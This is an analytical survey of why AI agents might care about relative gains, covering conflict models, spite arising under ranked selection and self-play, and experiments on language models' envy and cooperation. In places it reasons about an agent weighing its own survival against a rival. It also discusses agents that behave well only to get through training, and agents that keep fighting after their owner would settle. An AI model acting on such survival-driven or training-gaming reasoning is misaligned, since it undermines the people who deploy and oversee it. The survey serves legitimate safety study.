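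The result depends on the loser being eliminated permanently. Patience is useful in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because players can retaliate, but elimination removes the loser's chance to do so. If an ally could restore a defeated agent from a backup, the winner would have to keep paying for arms and would save much less by fighting.

Two other models add reasons for patient rivals to keep the peace. *The Costs of Conflict* (Smith and colleagues, 2014) finds that cooperation is more likely if the damage from war depends on how heavily the two sides are armed. This probably matters most for patient rivals, since they have more arms to use. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) includes trade, which war prevents. If A and B each gain more from trade in every period than they spend on arms, each would lose more by eliminating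 the other than it would save, so war isn't worthwhile however patient they are.

### Testing the effect on people

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two students contested a prize of 100 points per round, and each paid a fee of 30 points that stood for arms. They chose once, at the start, between "split" and "flip". If both chose to split, each earned 20 points in every round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random and the first prize shrank by 30 points. The winner earned 40 points in that round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 points and then earned nothing.

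The experimenters could not change how patient the students were, so they varied the chance that a match would continue for another round. With these payoffs, flipping earns more on average when that chance is above one in three.

| Chance of another round | Expected points if both split | Expected points if either flips | Choices to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
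| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The students chose conflict much more often when a match could continue. Since one student alone could force a fight, few pairs settled. But students chose to flip only slightly more often in the last row than in the row before it, even though the average advantage of fighting rose from 15 points to 75. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students were averse to risk. Only 39 of the 72 strictly followed the predicted pattern of flipping more often at both of the higher probabilities than at zero. Five never flipped and three always did.

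Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), used the same three probabilities in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found the opposite effect. His players behaved less opportunistically when the game was more likely to continue. They could punish each other in later rounds, whereas McBride and Skaperdas's students made one choice that settled the whole match. The two experiments are good evidence that the same change in the future can push people towards cooperation or conflict, depending on whether a victim can retaliate. A's position, in which one side expects to become weaker, is closer to that of players in an earlier experiment on declining bargaining power, where McBride and Skaperdas report that a longer future had a similar effect.

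### Holding out for better terms

Patience can also delay a deal between agents that do not fear each other. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states first bargain over which of two agreements to adopt, each waiting for the other to give way. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under that agreement. The more they care about the future, the easier either agreement is to enforce. But each state also puts more value on getting the agreement it prefers, because the benefits last, and minds another day of waiting less. Both states therefore hold out longer.

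In one of Fearon's examples, the better agreement is worth 20 per cent more to a state than the worse one, and both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest outcome the model allows, they take a year on average to agree. If the discount rate were only 1 per cent, the same formula would give an average of ten years.

A might turn down 3 and 6 for this reason, hoping that B will offer 4 and 5. An observer could mistake this for fear of B's strength. Making the offer final would show which it is, because an agent holding out for more would then sign, while an agent that expects an attack would still refuse. Fearon also points out that states have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement that neither side expects to last, so hard bargaining is often a sign that enforcement is not the main problem.

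Fearon's result is less likely to hold when the parties can propose any division they like. If they also know each other's payoffs, they typically settle at once in the standard models, however patient they are. They may still delay when each side is unsure how much the other loses by waiting, because a side can hold out to show that waiting hurts it little. A and B can divide computing power very finely, which should help them settle, though less so if each could hide how badly it needed the deal.

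### Leads that grow and leads that fade

How much a patient agent should worry about B's extra units depends on whether B's lead grows before the prize appears, as an early gain can in Fearon's model of bargaining over territory, or fades as A catches up. The table shows how this changes A's decision at c = 2, assuming that only the agents' strength in a fight changes after the deal.

| Strength when the prize appears | B's chance of winning | A signs if δ is below |
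|---|---|---|
| A 5, B 6 | 55% | No limit |
| A 3, B 6 | 67% | 0.29 |
| A 3, B 12 | 80% | 0.18 |
| A 3, B 24 | 89% | 0.15 |

If A can nearly catch up, B will not attack, and A can sign the deal no matter how patient it is. As B's lead grows, A must be less patient to accept. But the highest level of patience at which A accepts never falls below about 0.12, because A can lose at most its half of the prize plus the damage from the fight.

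A lead can also matter for longer without growing. If a new prize appears in every period and B fights for each one with the same advantage, A's threshold falls from 0.29 to 0.22, because A now expects the same loss each time.

The date of the first attack matters too. An agent with a δ of 0.9 refuses if the attack will come in the next period, but signs if a single attack is at least twelve periods away. A lead may not stay the same for that long.

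### Patience is different from the chance of surviving

McBride and Skaperdas note that, for risk-neutral players, the discount factor in their model could equally be the chance that the game continues. The two have the same effect as long as the players' actions don't change that chance. Suppose A has a δ of 0.95 but only a one-in-four chance of existing in the next period. If it doesn't value anything that happens after it is gone, it should give that period a weight of about 0.24, and it would sign at c = 2. It would look impatient, even though it would care about the next period almost as much as this one if it survived. If A instead wanted a computation finished, no matter by whom, and a successor could finish it, the prospect of being replaced would not lower the weight.

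B's chance of surviving also matters, because if B is gone by the time the prize appears, A can take all 30 units whether or not it signed. At c = 2, if A has a δ of 0.9 and is sure of its own survival, it should sign if it thinks B's chance of lasting that long is below about 32 per cent. A rival that may soon disappear is a poor partner in repeated play, because it has little to lose from later punishment, but it is also less dangerous.

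It is a mistake to fold an agent's chance of survival into a single discount factor when the deal itself affects that chance. Suppose A receives 1 unit now if it refuses the deal and 3 if it signs, plus 15 units in the next period if it is still running, with no other discounting. Its chance of surviving is 90 per cent if it refuses and 30 per cent if it signs, because signing makes B stronger. Refusing is then worth 14.5 units and signing 7.5. Someone who used 30 per cent in both cases would value refusing at only 5.5 and advise A to sign, because they would be treating the threat from B as a reason to discount the future.

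### Goals that end with a task

An agent might give full weight to every hour of a week-long task and none to anything afterwards, a pattern that no single discount factor describes. Such an agent should care about B's strength only if B could interfere before the week is over.

Fearon similarly distinguishes between cooperation that states expect to end, as when central banks work together to steady a currency, and cooperation that may last indefinitely, as under the rules of an international regime. In his model, states agree sooner when the gains will be available for only a short time, however patient they are, because holding out uses up a larger share of those gains. An agent with an hour left on its task would likewise have little reason to spend half that time bargaining.

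A short task makes a lopsided deal easier to accept, but it can make the agent harder to trust, because an agent that knows which round is last has no future cooperation to lose by defecting in it. Fearon notes that even a little uncertainty about the end date may remove this problem. The table compares three agents when c = 2 and B would need a year to prepare an attack.

| Agent | Repeated exchange in which it could cheat | Deal that would let B attack in a year |
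|---|---|---|
| Task ends today | May cheat near the end | Signs |
| Lasting goal, δ of 0.25 over a year | Cooperates if others catch cheating within a day | Signs |
| Lasting goal, δ of 0.9 over a year | Cooperates if others catch cheating within a day | Refuses |

An AI agent disposed only to finish its current task has little reason to track a rival's strength unless the rival threatens that task, but an agent with lasting goals may have strong reason to do so. An agent's instructions do not always show which kind it is. An ordinary-sounding instruction such as "Keep this network secure" has no end date, so an agent pursuing it would have to consider who might be able to attack the network in five years. How long the underlying system stays in use does not matter much either, because a system could work through thousands of short tasks without pursuing anything beyond the current one.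 It would have a longer horizon if it carried a goal from one task to the next.

A must also consider B's horizon. Suppose B would suffer its losses from fighting, c, when the prize appears but receive its extra 5 units one period later. At c = 2, B would attack only if its own δ were above 0.4. If B cared about nothing after its present task, and that task ended before it could use the prize, it would not attack. A could then let B have 6 units without much concern, provided that A knew what would happen to them afterwards. B's machines would still exist when the task was over, and whoever took control of them might have a longer horizon.

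## Training and selection on relative performance

An agent can come to act on relative gains even if no rival could attack it. Suppose a developer repeatedly pairs agents and offers each pair the deal that gives one agent 3 units and the other 6. The developer then deletes the agent with less and copies the one with more, tossing a coin if they are level. The developer always deletes an agent that accepts the smaller share, while one that refuses it stays level with its rival and survives half the time. After enough rounds, most of the remaining agents will refuse the deal when offered the smaller share, though none needs to have a goal about rank or to predict what a stronger rival might do.

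### Paying to harm a rival

Under such a rule, an agent does as well by making its rival lose a unit as by gaining one itself. It may even do well to accept a loss if its rival loses more. Hamilton (1970), in *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model*, asked whether evolution could favour an animal that accepts a loss to inflict a larger one on another. He called such behaviour spite, whatever the animal's motive. Whether evolution favours it depends on the size of the population.

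Suppose an act lowers an agent's score by 1 point and one opponent's score by 3. The agent gains relative to its opponents' average only if that average falls by more than 1 point. With N agents, the average falls by 3/(N − 1), so the agent gains relative to it only when there are fewer than four agents.

| Number of agents | Actor's loss | Average loss of the others | Actor's position against the average | Equivalent k |
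|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 ahead | No finite value |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 ahead | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Level | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 behind | 0.33 |
| 101 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 behind | 0.01 |

The last column gives the relative-gains weight, k, that would lead to the same choices towards that opponent, which is 1/(N − 2). With two agents, only the gap between them counts. In a group of two or three, this kind of selection would favour refusing a deal that gives the agent 3 and its opponent 6. In any larger group it would favour signing, because k is then below 2/3.

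The threshold is the same if a developer hands out a fixed number of copies in proportion to scores. If three agents have 100 points each, the act leaves the actor with 99 points out of 296, slightly more than a third. With five agents, the actor would have 99 out of 496, slightly less than a fifth. But if the developer keeps only the top scorer, the act is a mistake even with three agents, because the bystander still has 100 points and would be kept instead of the actor.

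A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative does better. In *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, Schaffer (1988) showed that in a finite population, a player with such a strategy acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own. This effect is stronger in smaller populations.

Such selection should worry A because it can make B more willing to attack. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's idea to small groups of players, such as neighbouring countries, and found that the stable preferences lead players to reject more peaceful divisions and fight instead. The earlier fight over a prize of 30 units shows why. B was twice as strong as A, each side lost c by fighting, and B attacked only if c was below 5. If B's score is compared only with A's,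 c cancels out because both sides lose it, and B attacks however large c is. With one bystander, and B's score compared with the average of the others' scores, B attacks if c is below 15. With nine bystanders, the limit is about 6. So even if A cares only about its own holdings, it may have to refuse a deal with a rival selected this way.

### When large numbers do not help

In a large population, harming one opponent barely lowers the average, so an agent selected for beating the average has almost no reason to harm itself in order to harm an opponent. Knowlton and Parker (1979) found in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite* that spite could be stable but would be slight in large populations. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with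 nothing. Under strong selection, spite was less common in populations of 100 than in populations of 10 or 20.

Whether a large population protects against spite depends on how selection works. If harming a rival doesn't reduce the actor's own payoff, it still improves the actor's standing slightly in a population of any size. If survival depends on pairwise matches, even a population of thousands gives no protection. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by Morgan and Steiglitz in which a type spreads according to its payoff minus its opponent's payoff in the same match. This model allows spite because each agent is in effect in a population of two, whereas standard models, which compare a type's payoff with the whole population's, rule it out.

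Selection can also favour harming rivals in a large population if the bystanders who benefit include copies of the actor. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue that harming others at random in a small population is selfish rather than spiteful, because weakening the competition leaves the actor with more surviving offspring. Harm that causes the actor a net loss can spread only if the victims are less closely related to the actor than the bystanders who benefit.

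Artificial agents could easily meet that condition if they could recognise their own copies. Suppose copies of A make up a share p of a large population, and one of them gives up 1 point to make an outsider lose 3. The population loses 4 points in total, so A's copies gain relative to the rest of the population if their loss of 1 is less than their proportional share of the total loss, 4p. This requires p to be above a quarter. If the copy chose its target at random, it would hit other copies of A too often for them to gain as a group. With recognition, a thousand agents that descend from three systems may therefore be as dangerous to one another as three agents.

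### From winning behaviour to a spiteful goal

An agent that wants its rivals to fail will do well under selection on rank, but so will an agent that wants to be copied and understands how the developer chooses. Surviving selection therefore doesn't show which goal an agent has. Once the developer stops ranking agents, only the spiteful one still has a reason to give up something of its own to make a rival lose.

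Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce the spiteful kind. The most direct occurs when harming others is a good proxy for a high score, as it is when developers select agents by rank. Spite may also work as a commitment device. If others believe an agent will accept heavy losses in a conflict, they give in to it more often, and training may reinforce the preference that makes the threat believable. This works only if the others can tell what the agent prefers.

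A model can also learn spite from people. Human demonstrators sometimes retaliate when they gain nothing by it, and human negotiators tend to overestimate how far their interests conflict, so a model that imitates them may learn to do the same. Finally, behaviour that was reasonable in training can generalise badly. Agents might learn to cooperate because each threatens endless punishment for a single defection. If nobody defects during training, nobody carries out the threat, so training never penalises its harshness. An agent may then be deployed with a disposition to punish far more than deterrence requires.

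Macé and colleagues are not confident that developers could use this knowledge to shape the goals of an agent whose training had otherwise gone wrong. Early habits may become lasting goals. Developers would then have to predict both which habits a training scheme produces and how those habits combine into a goal, and a habit of harming rivals might not affect that goal at all. Alternatively, the path of training may hardly matter, and the goal may depend on what scores best and which solutions a network finds most easily. In that case, a scoring rule that rewards harming rivals less should help, unless the network tends to acquire some unrelated goal and behave well only to get through training. These doubts apply equally to predictions that competitive training will make agents spiteful. It is safer to predict that such training will make harmful behaviour more common in situations like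 those in training.

### Tournaments without a reason to harm

Researchers who study cooperation often run tournaments like Axelrod's, so the choice of scoring rule matters in practice. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that organisers usually reward rank, because paying entrants in proportion to their points is impractical. Suppose players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma occasionally get a chance to remove 100 points from an opponent's score without changing their own and with no risk of detection. A player that wants points has no reason to do this, but one that wants a high rank always does, and would even give up a few points for the chance.

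His solution is to split the entrants at random into two groups. Each entrant plays only against members of the other group, and the organisers rank it only against members of its own. An entrant's opponents are then never its competitors, so it gains nothing by harming them. A should then sign a deal that gives it 3 units and B 6, because A only has to beat agents in its own group, and any of them that refused a similar deal would have only 1.

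With 40 entrants, each would meet 20 opponents under this design instead of 39, so the scores would be a less reliable guide to which strategies are good. The design can also fail if the organisers publish the strategies, because anyone can then run them all against one another and announce an overall winner. Entrants who expect this have a reason to be spiteful again. Publishing only the two rankings would make an overall comparison harder, but it would also hide how far behind the winner each runner-up finished.

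Oesterheld guesses that the problem is small in simple prisoner's dilemmas, which offer few ways to hurt another player at little loss to oneself, and larger in more complex games. Having many entrants doesn't always reduce the problem, because if only two have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other, their matches are effectively zero-sum.

A developer could use two groups in the same way to choose which agents to copy, as long as the matches were independent. If damage to an opponent carried over into its later matches, an agent might gain by changing how much its competitors could get from that opponent.

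### Giving an agent a relative objective on purpose

In the cases so far, concern for relative gains has been a by-product of selection. An owner who cares only about profit may also give an agent this concern deliberately, because rivals behave differently towards an agent that has it. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who hire managers to run competing firms. If an owner rewards a manager partly for sales, the manager produces more than would maximise profit. A rival manager who knows this expects a lower price and produces less, which leaves more of the market to the first firm.

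A relative objective can have the same effect. Suppose A and B sell the same product, and each unit earns its seller 30 minus the total number that both produce. If both agents maximise their own profit, each makes 10 units and earns 100. Now suppose A's owner gives it a relative-gains weight, k, of 0.5. A produces more, since extra output also lowers the price B receives, and B responds by producing less. A then makes 12 units and B makes 9. The table shows profits, with A's first.

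| | B has k = 0 | B has k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **A has k = 0** | 100, 100 | 81, 108 |
| **A has k = 0.5** | 108, 81 | 84, 84 |

The owners face a prisoner's dilemma over their agents' objectives. Each does better by choosing the relative objective, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Fershtman and Judd found the same with sales incentives, which in this example would reduce each firm's profit from 100 to 72. They also found that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows.

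Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1999), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, proved that in a wide class of games players who care about relative as well as absolute payoffs earn more than players who care only about their own. But a player can earn more than its rival and still earn less than it would have by caring only about its own payoff. Suppose A and B sell different products and compete by setting prices. Each has no costs and sells 30 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If both maximise profit, they earn 200 each. If A alone has a k of 0.5, so that it maximises its profit plus half its lead over B, it cuts its price and B follows. A then earns about 197 and B about 191, which leaves A's owner about 3 worse off. In markets of this kind, Fershtman and Judd found that owners do better to make their managers less aggressive, which encourages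 rivals to raise prices too.

The damage can be much greater when the agents can fight. Koçkesen and colleagues use a game in which two players each get 10 points if both yield and 1 if both fight. If only one fights, it gets 15 and the other gets 5. An agent with a k above 0.4 fights whatever its opponent does, because it prefers 1 each to getting 5 while its opponent gets 15. An opponent that knows this and cares only about its own points will yield, so the agent's owner gets 15. If both owners use such agents, both agents fight and get 2 points in total, instead of the 20 they would have got by yielding.

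Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn of such a "race to the bottom" among people who send AI agents to bargain for them. An employer can choose only among the temperaments of the people available to hire, but a developer may be able to choose an agent's preferences quite freely. Agents may also be able to read one another's source code, which would strengthen the strategy because a relative objective makes a rival yield only if the rival knows about it. An owner who couldn't prove what the agent wanted would suffer the losses from its aggression and gain little. The agent may also pursue for its own sake an objective that the owner chose only as a bargaining tactic, and could go on fighting after the owner would prefer to settle.

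### Which training methods reward harm

Many training methods involve comparison, but comparison creates a reason to harm others only if a model can affect what the developer compares it with. This condition holds when developers rank agents that interact with each other. Macé and colleagues recommend selecting such agents on absolute performance instead, though they regard it as an open question how often developers will train systems in ways that favour spite.

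*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning for language models typically judges an answer against other answers that the same model gave to the same prompt. Suppose a model answers a maths problem five times and gets it right twice. A correct answer scores 1, the other four average 0.25, and training strengthens the correct answer according to the difference of 0.75. The difference would be larger if the other answers were worse, but the answers aren't competing in the relevant sense, because the model produces each one separately and none can make the others worse. That would change if the attempts shared a workspace in which one could delete another's files.

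Zero-sum self-play rewards harming an opponent. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. Each player's reward was the negative of the other's. The method is attractive because the skills carry over to other tasks. One small model's average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, with no training on problems of that kind.

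Li and colleagues extended the approach by having language models write new games, which produced 29 families in 336 variants. Some are negotiations over resources in which each player's valuations are private. Trade could leave both players better off, but the scoring program always records either a draw or a win for one player and a loss for the other. If the win went to whoever gained more, a player that accepted 3 units when its opponent got 6 would lose.

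In self-play, the model plays against a copy of itself, and the two sides' rewards add up to zero. The harm to the opponent still doesn't cancel out, because training updates the model for each side separately and treats the other side's moves as part of the surroundings. Training therefore strengthens whatever made the opponent lose. The model might learn only to try to win games. Its higher scores on reasoning tests can't show whether it also learned to treat other agents' gains as losses.

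| Method | What the developer compares the model with | Can the model make it worse? | Does harm pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking agents that interact | Its opponents | Yes | Yes, above all with few contenders |
| Two-group tournament | Agents it never meets | No | No |
| Several answers to one prompt | Its own other answers | Not if they run separately | No |
| Zero-sum self-play | A copy playing the other side | Yes | Yes, within the game |

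Macé and colleagues suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that build the same abilities. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who did this might lose a few points on reasoning tests. Their model first learned by imitating a larger model's play, which raised its average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5 per cent, and self-play then raised it to 64.9. Training instead on the same amount of material from the larger model, but on reasoning problems, raised the average from 45.5 to 60.8. Negotiation games could stay if each side's reward were the value of what it ended up holding, since a model in A's place would then earn more from 3 units than from 1, whatever B received.

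## Evidence from states, people and AI systems

A developer who had trained a model by self-play would want to know whether it now treated other agents' gains as losses. Counting how often the model defects in a prisoner's dilemma would not show this, because with Axelrod's payoffs a player might defect to get 5 points instead of 3, to avoid getting 0, or to finish ahead of the other player.

### A test that could separate them

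Suppose instead that A receives 3 units whatever it does, and decides only whether B receives 3 or 6. A's payoff is fixed, so greed can't affect the choice. In one version of the experiment, B's units expire before B can use them against A. In the other, B can carry them into a later contest with A over a prize. An agent whose concern for relative gains is purely instrumental would hold B to 3 only in the second version, while one with a terminal concern would do so in both.

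Requiring A to give up some of its own gain to hold B to 3 shows how much A cares about relative gains. If A must give up x units, Grieco's formula implies that it will do so when its relative-gains weight, k, is above x/(3 − x).

| Most that A will pay | Implied k |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |

If A is willing to give up at most 0.5 units when B's units expire and at most 1.5 when they do not, its k is 0.2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Most of its concern in the second case is then about what B might do with the units.

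Inequity aversion could produce the same choices, so A should also choose whether B gets 3 or 0. An inequity-averse agent would choose 3, but one that wanted to be ahead would choose 0. The experimenter could also let B keep its units but ensure that B would lose more than it gained by attacking. An agent that had been giving up its own units because it feared an attack should then stop.

### Governments and voters

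Nobody can run such a test on governments, so scholars have had to infer governments' motives from what they signed and said. Grieco's 1990 book, *Cooperation among Nations*, examined how the United States and the European Community carried out codes on non-tariff trade barriers negotiated in the Tokyo Round, the GATT talks of the 1970s. Some codes worked much better than others, and Grieco found that fear of cheating explained little of the difference. The Community was less cooperative where it expected the United States to gain more, for instance from the opening of government contracts to foreign firms. Comparing codes gives better evidence than collecting complaints, but opening those contracts also threatened European firms with losses, so the comparison did not hold Europe's own payoff constant.

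In 1991 Michael Mastanduno studied three American disputes with Japan, over a jointly developed fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. American officials worried about Japan's relative gains in all three, but the worry had much less effect on policy for television. The rival was the same each time, so a theory based only on the threat from rivals can't explain the difference. Fearon's objection also applies here, since officials may have wanted high-technology industries for their benefits at home.

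Liberman studied cases of trade between countries that later went to war and found little concern for relative gains, though it should have been easy to find there if such concern rises with danger.

Survey experiments can hold a country's own gain fixed. In 2017 Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim described trade policies to a national sample of Americans, varying how many jobs each policy would create or destroy in the United States and in the partner country. Some respondents, especially those who saw trade as a competition, preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both. A desire for larger American gains can't explain that preference. But Mutz and Kim did not vary whether the partner could turn its gains into a threat, so the respondents may have feared the partner or may just have wanted to be ahead of it. The laboratory experiment on patience can't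 separate these motives either, because its players could eliminate a rival but could not choose how much that rival gained.

### Dividing points with a peer

Psychologists measure social value orientation, the weight that someone puts on other people's payoffs, with a questionnaire that comes close to the first half of the test. Researchers now use it with language models. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) explains the scoring. Each of six questions offers nine ways of allocating points to oneself and another person. The researcher averages each person's points over the six choices, subtracts 50 from both averages, and divides the other person's result by the chooser's. The score is the angle whose tangent is this ratio. A score below −12.04 degrees counts as competitive, one between −12.04 and 22.45 as individualist, one between 22.45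 and 57.15 as cooperative, and a higher one as altruistic.

One of the standard questions fixes the chooser's points at 85 and lets the other person's range from 15 to 85. This is the choice that A faces in the test, but the final angle combines the answer with five others. An agent that followed Grieco's formula with a k of 0.7 would give the other person 15 points on this question and would refuse the original deal of 3 and 6. Yet its overall angle would be about −8 degrees, which counts as individualist. Its angle would fall to about −16 degrees and count as competitive only if k were above 0.75. Researchers who want to measure concern for relative gains would therefore learn more from this one answer than from the angle.

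Ramamoorthy and colleagues designed their own choice task for eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. A model chose one of four options, and the experimenters then told it that it was ahead of or behind a peer, by a small or a large margin. After the model decided whether to switch, they told it which option the peer had supposedly chosen and gave it another chance to switch. They ran 896 conversations with each of three payoff tables. In the payoffs below, the model's own points come first.

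| Option | Constant gap | Increasing gap | Decreasing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 9 |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, −2 |
| 4 | −3, −5 | −1, −6 | −3, −4 |

Ramamoorthy and colleagues intended the gap in the first table to be the same for every option, so that a model would have no reason to do anything but maximise its own points. But option 1 leaves the model 2 points behind, while the others put it 2 points ahead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose option 2 every time, which implies a k above 1/4 in Grieco's formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained one of these choices partly by saying that it gave a modest advantage over the other model, which it called reasonable "in a competitive evaluation". It may have been responding to the prompt, which described the task as an evaluation.

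An agent that wants a lead has no reason to choose option 3 or 4 in the first table over option 2, which gives the same lead with more points. But Qwen 3 30B switched from option 1 to option 3 after an aggressive move by its peer. Ramamoorthy and colleagues interpret the switch as putting relative position ahead of points. Retaliation, a wish to hurt the peer or a mistake would explain it better, because option 2 would have given Qwen the same lead and 3 more points.

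They also report that the models' tendency to push the peer's points down was strongest in the third table. They measure this tendency as the gap between the peer's points and the most the peer could have received, divided by the possible range. A model that chose option 2 in every table would score 0.42 in the first, 0.46 in the second and 0.62 in the third. Part of the increase could therefore come from the tables, without any change in what the models chose.

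The differences between models are harder to dismiss. Grok-3-mini mostly chose the option that gave it the most points, while Llama 4 Maverick shifted towards options that imposed heavy losses on its peer. In the second table, choosing either option that takes points from the peer implies a k above 2. Fear of the peer is unlikely to explain such a choice, because the peer could not use its points for anything later. But a model might have made the same choices because it cared about its place in the evaluation, rather than because it wanted to be ahead for its own sake.

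Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires about envy. Gemini 2.0 Flash described being surpassed by "a lesser model" as infuriating, but it gave the most modest answers of the eight models when asked to compare itself with an imagined sibling. Such answers are probably better evidence of how readily a model takes on a role than of how it would treat a rival.

### Unfair offers

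Economists often separate the dislike of having less than others (α) from the dislike of having more (β). An agent that wants to be ahead would have a positive α and a negative β. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used the ultimatum game to estimate both for Gemma, an open model from Google. Its α was about 0.45 and its β about 0.54, whereas in people α is usually higher. By these estimates, being ahead lowers Gemma's utility more than being behind by the same amount. In A's place, an agent with these values would value the deal of 3 and 6 at 2 − 3 × 0.45, or about 0.6, and would sign.

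Even an α of 0.45 may overstate Gemma's envy. Gemma accepted any offer above zero, but in the standard model an agent with that α rejects any offer below about 24 per cent of the total. A responder that accepts every offer above zero should have an α close to zero.

Models also seem fairly tolerant of inequality between others. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how people and models allocate goods. In one problem, only one allocation gave everyone equal value. People chose it in 32.6 per cent of their answers, GPT-4o chose it once in 100, and the other models never did. The models tended to prefer allocations that produced more value in total. But an agent that tolerates inequality between others can still mind when a rival gets more than it does.

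Some models give up money to punish unfairness. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), each model watched one player split $30 with another, in 60 trials. The model could accept the split and receive $10, or pay part of its $10 to wipe out the first player's earnings. Several of the five models punished unfair splits roughly as people do. An agent that wanted to earn more than the first player would have had a reason to pay even when the split was fair, so punishing only unfair splits is evidence against rivalry.

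### Telling models to compete

Prompts can make a model behave as if it cared about relative gains. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gave models a description of social value orientation and assigned each an angle to represent in Port of Mars, a game about a colony with shared needs. Models with lower angles rejected more trades and more often asked for more than they offered. An agent that refuses to trade may therefore be following its instructions. Its behaviour may also reflect self-interest rather than rivalry, because a purely selfish trader would also ask for more than it offered.

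In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested whether competition between teams changes how models treat one another. Six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with Axelrod's payoffs, and could leave a match early. The prompts called the moves "action_a" and "action_b" to avoid suggesting which was cooperative. The first condition had no teams. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other. In the third, players also played their own team-mates. Tonini and Galke ran each condition five times with each of three small open models. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

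| Opponents | Goal stated in the prompt | Qwen3 | Phi-4 | Cogito |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no teams | Highest personal score | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Rival team only | Highest group score | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Rivals and team-mates | Highest group and personal score | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when they met both rivals and team-mates. Tonini and Galke take this as evidence that combining repeated contact with competition between groups produces more cooperation than either does alone, as some researchers have argued for humans.

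The instructions may be enough to explain the result. Cooperating with a team-mate always earns the team more points, 6 instead of 5 if the team-mate cooperates and 5 instead of 2 if the team-mate defects. Against the other team, defecting always improves a team's score relative to its rival's. A team playing only to win would therefore cooperate in every match between team-mates and in none against rivals. In the last condition, 6 of the 15 matches are between team-mates, so such a team would cooperate 40 per cent of the time if all matches were equally long. Phi-4's overall rate was close to this, and both Phi-4 and Qwen3 cooperated much more within their teams than outside them.

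Phi-4 and Qwen3 also cooperated more on the first move of a match, when the prompt hid the opponent's identity and team. Phi-4's rate rose from 29 per cent against rivals alone to 43 per cent in the last condition, and Qwen3's from 26 to 39 per cent. But two of the five possible opponents were now team-mates, which made cooperating with an unknown opponent a better choice. Cogito did not follow this pattern, but it also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so it may not have understood the game.

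The experiment shows that small models can treat the same move differently depending on whose score counts. It can't show that rivalry makes a model care about relative gains, because the prompt's goal changed along with the teams. All three goals were also defined in terms of the "highest" score, which is a matter of rank. A fairer comparison would be to instruct every model to earn as many points as it could, then add a rival team without changing that goal.

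### The same game in different units

A model whose choices followed Grieco's formula with a stable k should choose the same way whether a prompt counted payoffs in cents or in dollars. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this with five commercial models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Each model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against itself, in which the payoffs were penalties to minimise. The baseline penalties were 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and 0 for a lone defector and 10 for its victim. Han and colleagues multiplied these numbers by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompts in five languages. Each player's prompt also included the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". They ran 10,000 games in total.

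The last two columns show how many percentage points higher cooperation was under the cooperative instruction than under the selfish one. The smallest scales are the two at which no penalty exceeded 1.

| Model | Range of cooperation across scales | Effect at the smallest scales | Effect at larger scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | −14 | +2 |
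| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40–49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok 4.20 usually defected or usually cooperated, depending on the units. With the smallest penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including how models represent fractions and how each company trains them, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Comparisons between languages need particular care, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but told the model to maximise a reward.

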